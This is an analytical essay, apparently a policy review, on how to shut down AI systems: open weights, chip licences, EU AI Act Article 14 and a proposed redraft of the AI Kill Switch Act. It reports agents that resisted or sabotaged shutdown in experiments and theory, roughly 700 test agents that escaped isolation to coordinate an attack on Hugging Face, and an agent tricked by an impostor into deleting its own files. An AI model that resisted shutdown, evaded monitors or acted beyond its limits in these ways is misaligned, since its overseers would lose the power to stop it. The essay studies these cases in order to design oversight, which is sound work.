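A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, even if it stops hosting the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model offline, and can remove any stop command from the software that came with it.

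The developer could withdraw the licence to use the model. California's AI Transparency Act uses this method for a narrow purpose. If a provider learns that a licensee has modified its system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. This may work against a company that can be located and has a reputation to protect, but it would do little to stop a criminal. The websites that distribute weights could also take a file down, which would prevent new downloads but leave existing copies in use. Perez found no legal instrument addressed to these sites.

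People can still interfere with what a downloaded model does. If someone uses it to attack a hospital, an internet provider can cut the attacker's connection and the hospital can block the traffic. But these measures deal with one attacker at a time. The developer cannot undo publishing the weights, so any decision about whether the model is too dangerous to release has to be made beforehand.

### The break-in that the victim stopped

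The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, resulted from a test of hacking abilities that OpenAI ran on its models with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began to coordinate, and about 700 took part in the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The company disclosed the incident on 21 July, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Early accounts described a single rogue system. Reports in August by OpenAI and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, revealed the number of agents.

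Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but it could not switch off models belonging to a company it had not identified. OpenAI was able to switch them off but had not yet connected them with the attack. Even a perfect shutdown mechanism at OpenAI would therefore not have helped Hugging Face during those four days. If the agents had moved on to another company, that company would have had to defend itself too.

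Earlier detection at OpenAI would have helped more than a better off switch. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The company has an interest in saying so, and it reached this conclusion already knowing about the attack, which doesn't show that the guardrails would detect an unfamiliar one. If it is right, OpenAI was monitoring an internal test with reduced safeguards less closely than its public products. It plans to confine tests more tightly, monitor the models' written reasoning and centralise its response to incidents.

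The incident also exposed a stopping point that is not among Perez's six, the channel through which the agents coordinated. Cutting that channel might have prevented hundreds of agents from working together, though it would not have switched any of them off.

### Whether an agent will accept being switched off

All these stops are easier to use if the agent does not work against them. Some leading models have resisted shutdown in artificial experimental scenarios, though clearer instructions often reduced the resistance. The results do not establish how common resistance is in ordinary use. Theorists have tried to work out when an agent would have a reason to resist.

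*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that learn by trial, error and reward. In its example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for an outdoor trip falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. Because shutdowns reduce its reward, a robot might also learn to disable its shutdown button.

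One way to keep a robot from learning to avoid interruptions is to make it learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Some common learning methods already allow this. Q-learning, for example, values an action by the best move available afterwards, even if a person forces the robot to do something else. A related method called Sarsa uses the move the robot actually makes, so interruptions distort what it learns, but a simple change fixes this. There is a proof that repeated interruptions need not teach an agent to avoid them, provided that they do not prevent it from exploring and that the reward is correctly designed. The problem is harder when an agent can work out for itself what a stop button does.

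*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to do what is good for a person but is uncertain whether its plan is good. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a good plan is worth +10 to the person, a bad plan is worth -10, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is good, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (-10) = 2 on average. Waiting for a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because good plans go ahead and bad ones are stopped. The robot does better by leaving the off switch working, since it learns from the person's decision whether the plan is good.

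| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs one time in ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting should wait whenever the person's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. If the robot is 95% confident and the person errs one time in ten, the robot does better by bypassing the switch. This is sometimes sensible. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

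But the robot's confidence may be misplaced. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what they want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) constructs cases in which a system has learned the wrong objective and avoids its shutdown button for a trivial gain. Developers could make the robot as uncertain as possible, but it would then be of little use. The original game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could get that information elsewhere, it might disable the switch first and decide afterwards.

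Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, is more pessimistic. Three theorems, each with its own conditions, suggest that useful agents will often want to interfere with a shutdown button:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it. One that prefers shutdown will try to cause it.
- An agent that makes fine distinctions between outcomes will usually have such a preference. Take one that prefers discovering more facts to fewer, with anything from zero to five facts in a short run or a long one. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent must prefer one run to the other in at least 30 of them.
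- A patient agent will sometimes accept a loss now in order to control the button later, and a more patient one will accept a larger loss.

Patience and fine distinctions are much of what makes an agent useful, so developers cannot easily do without them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a request to shut down changes the situation. A dog that would rather eat food it found on the pavement may still drop it when its owner asks. Likewise, an urgent request to stop gives an agent new evidence that continuing could be disastrous. This is a good reply for agents that care about what people want and interpret the request correctly, but it does not resolve Thornley's worry that nobody can yet be confident of having trained such an agent.

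Thornley has since proposed training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents in simple grid games. Thorstad objects that this training makes agents less useful. In a game that lasts two steps unless the agent extends it to five, an ordinary agent extends it to collect a second coin, while the neutral agent does so only half the time. The neutral agent loses more when there is more to gain from continuing.

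*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Perez, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that no finite penalty for disobedience can guarantee that evading shutdown is never worthwhile. The shutdown command has to rank above every other goal.

None of this theory offers a guarantee that a legislator could rely on. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot change, much as a factory's emergency stop does not depend on the robot's program. Such controls can be feasible because a model can only produce a request to send an email, which ordinary software then carries out. Revoking that software's password blocks the email regardless of the model's output, provided that the agent has no other way to send it.

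An agent can also stop too readily. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs a reliable check on who is giving it.

### What was missing in past incidents

Perez's incident study draws on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez used 80 incidents to develop the method, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently code the other 1,400. Each model recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

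The study recorded no stop in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80%). It did not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop. For example, it recorded no stop when a security robot knocked over a small child in a shopping centre in 2016, although the owners took their robots out of service within days. In many such cases there was little time to intervene.

Technical cut-offs inside the system accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers were responsible for the rest.

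Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 had one available that nobody used. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing:

| Incidents | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 632 | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Autonomous systems | 5 | 30 |

(The last two rows overlap.) The overall result suggests that legislators should worry more about who may order a stop than about building the means to carry it out, while the result for autonomous systems suggests the opposite. But only six of the 30 autonomous systems that lacked the technical means were software agents, which is far too few to establish what frontier agents lack. Most of the others were vehicles and robots. Resistance to being stopped appeared in only two of the 1,213 incidents, one involving a robotaxi and the other a chatbot.

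Language models made it possible to code every incident twice, but the two models often disagreed. They gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but about whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.32 for feasibility, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Perez notes that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or serious, and changed the coding of five.

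The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less certain, because Perez gives no figure for how often the models agreed on it. It also depends on how deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms are classified. Perez counts them as cases of missing authority, while accepting that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance. Treating that as a technical gap would move many cases into the missing technology category. The finding that most incidents ran without a stop is much more certain.

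### Off-switches in the chips

Some researchers want to build the stop mechanism into the processors. In 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed "operating licenses" for AI chips in a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. A security module on each chip would let it run only with a licence key that someone renews periodically. In later work by James Petrie and Aarne, the chip would stop unless the manufacturer or a regulator authorised it to continue.

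Chip licensing would work where other ways of stopping a model cannot. A chip without a valid licence would not run downloaded weights or a stolen copy of a model, regardless of what the model or its user did, and even if the developer no longer existed. The AI Kill Switch Act does not expressly require chip licensing.

The most obvious objection to stopping chips by refusing to renew their licences is that it is slow. If licences last 30 days and chips renew them at different times, a chip will run for another 15 days on average after the decision to refuse renewal. Daily licences would cut that to 12 hours, but a 12-hour failure of the licensing service would then stop about half the chips, compared with fewer than 2% under 30-day licences. Letting chips renew early would protect them from such failures but would make a deliberate stop slower again.

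Letting a licence lapse would also stop legitimate work, since the same chips may run an attacker's agent in the morning and a hospital's records system in the afternoon. Chips already in use lack the module, and a manufacturer in another country could leave it out. A chip's owner has plenty of time to try to defeat the check. Anyone who stole the licensing keys, or a government that controlled them legally, could threaten to shut down data centres around the world. Foreign buyers have good reason to fear this, after an American order in June 2026 cut off their access to Fable 5. As Perez points out, much depends on who decides whether to renew a licence and on what evidence.

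These objections are strong against using chip licences for emergency shutdowns, but weaker against using them as a slow last resort for models that have escaped every other control. Even that last resort would require years of replacing chips. In most emergencies, a cloud provider that can identify the customer can switch off that customer's machines without new hardware. Perez would let the responsible agency order infrastructure companies to do this when serious harm is imminent.

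## How precisely a shutdown duty should be worded

A legislature can word a duty to make an AI system stoppable by naming a device, setting a measurable result or stating a goal. The American rule that a foot control must work a car's brakes names a device. A limit of 70 m for stopping from 100 km/h sets a result, and a duty to have "adequate brakes" would state a goal. An inspector can check for a pedal in seconds and measure a stopping distance on a track, but two inspectors may disagree about what is adequate. Wording that names a device goes out of date most easily. The foot-control requirement became an obstacle for driverless cars, while NHTSA's proposal for those cars keeps the 70 m limit.

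### The "stop" button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk AI system safely, but it sets no measurable standard for doing so. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or decides which emergency patients to treat first. Under paragraph 4(e), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

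The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must build the stop function. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, chooses who has the right to use that function. If a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients, the maker supplies the stop function and the hospital might assign it to the nurse in charge. The safe state could be a list in order of arrival or the last ranking that a doctor approved. Either could keep someone with a heart attack waiting, and the act lets the maker choose.

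Perez points out that no public authority may press the stop button itself. Authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a system, and a deployer must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the provider's instructions. The act sets out who must notify whom, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

The wording gives makers some room to avoid the duty. They must enable oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", and they may leave some measures to the deployer instead of building them in. Because the clause joins "intervene" and "interrupt" with "or", a maker could argue that a system needs no stop at all if staff can adjust how it operates. Regulators would probably reject that argument if staff could adjust only the system's output, since the preceding paragraph already covers overriding outputs.

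The duty can also move to a company less able to carry it out. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider. The original developer may still run the model on its servers, but it owes the new provider only information, technical access and other assistance. Perez notes that, under the act, this help is mainly for the checks before sale.

Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, including those built on a frontier model, but not to the model itself. The European Commission can require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That power does not require the developer to build in a means of stopping the model.

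### The standard that should fill the gap

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards for detail, as European machinery law does. The Commission first asked the European standards bodies, CEN and Cenelec, for AI standards in 2023. After they reported significant delays, the Commission replaced that request with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. The decision asked for standards on ten subjects, including human oversight, with test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable.

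The bodies missed the deadline. In December 2025 Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), was still issuing interim guidance for companies while they waited. A draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, went out for public comment on 7 August 2026, more than eleven months late. Its contents list, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards institute, includes clauses on:

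- the time available to react
- cases where people cannot technically intervene in real time
- overload and conflict
- testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily

The draft also distinguishes four actions an overseer may take: disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it, or moving the system to a safe state. No heading mentions a stop button, so the drafters seem to have replaced the device with a function. This is sensible for software, where an on-screen button may depend on the program it is supposed to stop. But the clause on reaching a safe state is about a page long at most, and BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing for the standard, describes the standard as not specific to any sector. A clause that short, covering both hiring software and emergency triage, probably cannot specify which state is safe for either.

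The EU has postponed the duty through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives the standards bodies time to finish, but until December 2027 Article 14 will not require a company selling hiring software to provide a stop.

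### How other fields turned words into tests

Each of the older fields began with wording hardly more exact than the AI Act's, but in those fields regulators or engineers later added something an outsider could examine.

| Field | Legal phrase | Resulting specification | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 3 cars | The driver can override the system or switch it off | Driver input past a set threshold takes priority; the car normally waits at least ten seconds after a transition demand before it starts to stop | An independent testing body examines the car and the maker's thresholds |
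| Factory robots | Stop the hazard as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" | One action triggers a category 0 or 1 stop, and the button latches | The designer shows that dangerous failures are rare enough, by default at most three per million hours |
| Drones (class C5) | A reliable, predictable means of ending the flight, independent of flight control | A separate device forces the drone down and softens the impact | A draft standard sets pass criteria for architecture, descent and impact |
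| Insulin controllers | "Safe therapy is maintained" when communication fails | For one product, no more than the preprogrammed insulin after 20 minutes without readings | The FDA reviews the maker's evidence, including a study with users |

The law on robots can require a specific device because a robot arm is usually safe once it stops, but a stopped insulin pump can be as dangerous as a faulty one, so the rule for insulin controllers states a goal instead. AI systems differ from one another at least as much as robots differ from insulin pumps, which is a good reason not to prescribe one device for all of them. But the insulin rule works only because a regulator checks how each maker meets the goal before sale. Most AI systems go through no such review, so a goal alone would leave companies to decide for themselves whether they had met it.

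### Means, authority, evidence and knowledge

Perez examines any stop along four dimensions, which can also be used to find what a clause leaves open. Perez calls them technical affordances (the means of stopping, including their speed and side effects), interruption authority, epistemic triggers (the evidence that justifies a stop) and epistemic standing (whose knowledge counts, for instance whether a passer-by's observation is enough or an expert's is required).

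For software that ranks job applicants, Article 14 outlines the means of shutdown and gives authority to the employer's overseers, but it doesn't specify what evidence should trigger a shutdown. Applicants may be the most likely to notice a fault, for example if everyone over fifty in a professional network receives a rejection within a minute. Yet the law gives them the least weight. They can complain to the authorities, who must take the complaint into account but need not act on it.

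Anthropic clearly had the technical means to withdraw Fable 5, so better equipment would not have settled the June 2026 dispute over the model. Perez argues that the parties disagreed about whether the government or the company should decide, what evidence was enough, and above all who should have the last word on the model's safety.

Laws outside Europe and the United States cover different parts of the problem. A South Korean statute allows the head of any central government agency to order an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The trigger is fairly clear, but several agencies could give conflicting orders, or each could wait for another to act. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to respond to serious incidents and allows the authorities to order a suspension. Perez considers this the most complete division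 of responsibilities among the national laws surveyed. None of these laws specifies how quickly a stop must take effect.

### Rewriting four words of the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. Congress, would require large developers to be able to "shut down such technology". In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. Feldgoise and colleagues similarly argue that whoever issues an order needs to know where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to verify the result.

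A fuller version of the four words could answer some of these questions in advance. It might read as follows, with placeholder figures that a regulator would have to justify:

1. **Object.** The company can stop every copy of the model that it runs or that a cloud provider runs for it, revoke its agents' credentials and cancel their scheduled tasks.
2. **Authorised person.** A named duty officer can order this at any hour, and so can the Secretary of Homeland Security.
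3. **Trigger.** The officer must act if a system interferes with a control or enters a network without permission, or if an outsider supplies credible evidence that it is attacking them.
4. **Time limit.** New output ends within 15 minutes and everything else within four hours.
5. **End state.** No copy answers requests, no agent credential works, and critical customers are on a fallback that they have already tried.
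6. **Regular test.** The company demonstrates the shutdown on live equipment every three months.
7. **Restart.** The system resumes only after somebody other than the duty officer has confirmed in writing that the cause is gone.

The duty's object is borrowed from rules for factory robots, where a stop control must also stop linked equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. Complying would mostly involve administrative work. A developer would need an up-to-date list of where its model runs and contracts that oblige each cloud provider to cooperate. The clause excludes copies that third parties have downloaded, since no company could comply with a duty to stop them. It also leaves out cutting the electricity. Colgan and colleagues report that on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection in two recent events. American officials also have no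 fast, lawful way to order a power cut.

The idea of an authorised person comes from drone rules, which give one pilot final authority over each flight. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one authorised person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or five or six once holidays and illness are included. Their salaries would be trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. The greater drawback is the risk that an impostor persuades the person on duty to shut the system down, or that the person on duty hesitates to switch off the company's main product.

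The model for the trigger is the Level 3 car, which has to respond to listed failures and events rather than to a general sense of danger. False alarms are the main problem. If a developer's agents perform a million tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, the duty officer gets a hundred false alarms a day, or one about every 14 minutes. A list can also miss harm that builds up gradually, when an agent goes too far through a series of individually reasonable steps. In an experiment that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95% of such violations, on average nearly four steps in advance. A trigger could therefore include a warning from a monitor, but someone would have to set the monitor's sensitivity.

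California's PAUSE Act, a bill on companion chatbots that did not become law, shows how exact a trigger can be. If a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stay silent until a human moderator reviewed the exchange. A company could easily program that rule. But exact thresholds usually miss some similar cases, and this one would have missed a user who wrote about suicide on Monday morning and again on Thursday afternoon.

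The redrafted time limit is based on California's rules on driverless cars. California's limits end when the company responds, but the redrafted one runs until the stop takes effect. Speed matters because 700 agents, each taking one action every five seconds, would take 126,000 actions in 15 minutes. But a short limit makes an orderly shutdown harder, and the four-hour allowance for the rest could let a scheduled payment go out. Microsoft's 2022 standard for its own AI products requires developers to describe how long a rollback takes to reach every endpoint, but sets no maximum.

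A shutdown duty can also specify what happens after shutdown, as with closed-loop medical devices, which have to enter a defined fallback mode when automatic control ends. For frontier AI, the fallback would be an older model. This is probably the most expensive addition to the duty, because the developer has to keep that model secure and ready to load, and hospitals have to spend staff time testing it. Someone must also decide which customers are critical, and many companies will ask to be included.

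The requirement for regular tests also comes from drone rules, which make pilots check their control links before take-off. Each test would interrupt service, and four ten-minute tests a year would use 40 of the roughly 53 minutes of annual downtime that a promise of 99.99% availability allows. Testing one region at a time would reduce the disruption but leave the full shutdown untested. Even with quarterly tests, a fault arising at a random time would go unnoticed for about 45 days on average.

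At least some of the tests should include an agent that tries to keep running. Perez cites experiments with thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, though the scenarios were artificial.

The restart condition draws on the latching button on factory robots and the lesson of the Therac-25, whose operators could resume treatment by pressing a single key. A company that earns $500 million a year from a model loses about $1.4 million for each day the restart is delayed, and one that earns $50 billion loses about $137 million. These losses put heavy pressure on the person who signs off on the restart, so after an official order it would be safer if that person did not work for the company.

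### Leaving the details to standards

Congress need not put all seven additions into the statute, because the Department of Homeland Security could include them in the binding rule, which the bill would require within 90 days of enactment. That is very little time, given that NHTSA allowed two months for public comments on the brake pedal alone. The department's voluntary standards would not be due until 180 days after enactment. The department must renew the rule every year, so the standards might not influence a binding text until day 455, nine months after they appear. Reversing the order, or making both due at 180 days, would delay the rule by three months but probably improve it.

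Supporters of leaving the details to standards argue that statutes become outdated. The engineers who write the electrical standard for machines could drop its requirement for hard-wired emergency stops without a parliament's approval. AI changes faster than factory equipment, and a statute passed in June 2026 that tried to list every place to halt an agent would probably have omitted the message channel through which OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack in July.

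*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that requirements drawn from Article 14 could multiply without limit, down to the overseers' skills and the maximum length of their shifts. A checklist makes compliance simple to check but may do little to reduce the risk. It is also unclear how often to repeat the assessment.

Aviation has a precisely worded duty that pilots usually ignore. Pilots who approach a runway too fast or too high are supposed to break off the landing and try again. According to a study Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of these unstable approaches, even though they have the means. This suggests that precise wording isn't enough to secure compliance, but precision does make compliance measurable, because nobody could have calculated the 3% without a clear definition of an unstable approach.

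Two accidents on the same escalator at Davis station give a further reason to measure results. In February 2026, riders walked past the stop button while a man lay fatally trapped. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue does not prove that the campaign worked, but a law that measures the time to a stop would distinguish the two cases, which a law requiring only a marked button does not.

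The first argument against relying on standards is the delay in Europe, where the human oversight standard is still a draft more than three years after the first request. A company that follows a standard gains no presumption that it complies with the law until the Commission has accepted the standard and published its reference. Under the American bill, the standards would be voluntary, and the bill doesn't provide that following them counts as compliance.

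Vague words also let companies decide what they have promised. OpenAI's safety framework commits it to "halt further development" if a model reaches the highest risk level, until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued. That may have been a reasonable response to an uncertain result, but few outsiders would have expected a commitment to "halt" to allow it.

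Public access to the standards is a smaller problem. The EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards in 2024, as the European Commission acknowledges in its request. But DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight. That price might deter a patients' group that wants to know what its hospital's AI must do when it stops, though it won't matter to a large developer.

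The strongest objection is that some of the missing details are not technical. Engineers are well placed to specify how fast a shutdown can work and how to test it, but they have no special authority to decide whether a minister may order one, how much evidence the minister needs, or whether a victim's report counts. If the statute leaves those points open, a standards committee may settle them without a mandate, but more likely nobody will. Legislators should therefore decide who may order a shutdown, what triggers it and when the system may restart. They can leave response times and test methods to standards, but they need a fallback in case the standards are late, such as the Commission's power to write substitutes under European machinery law.
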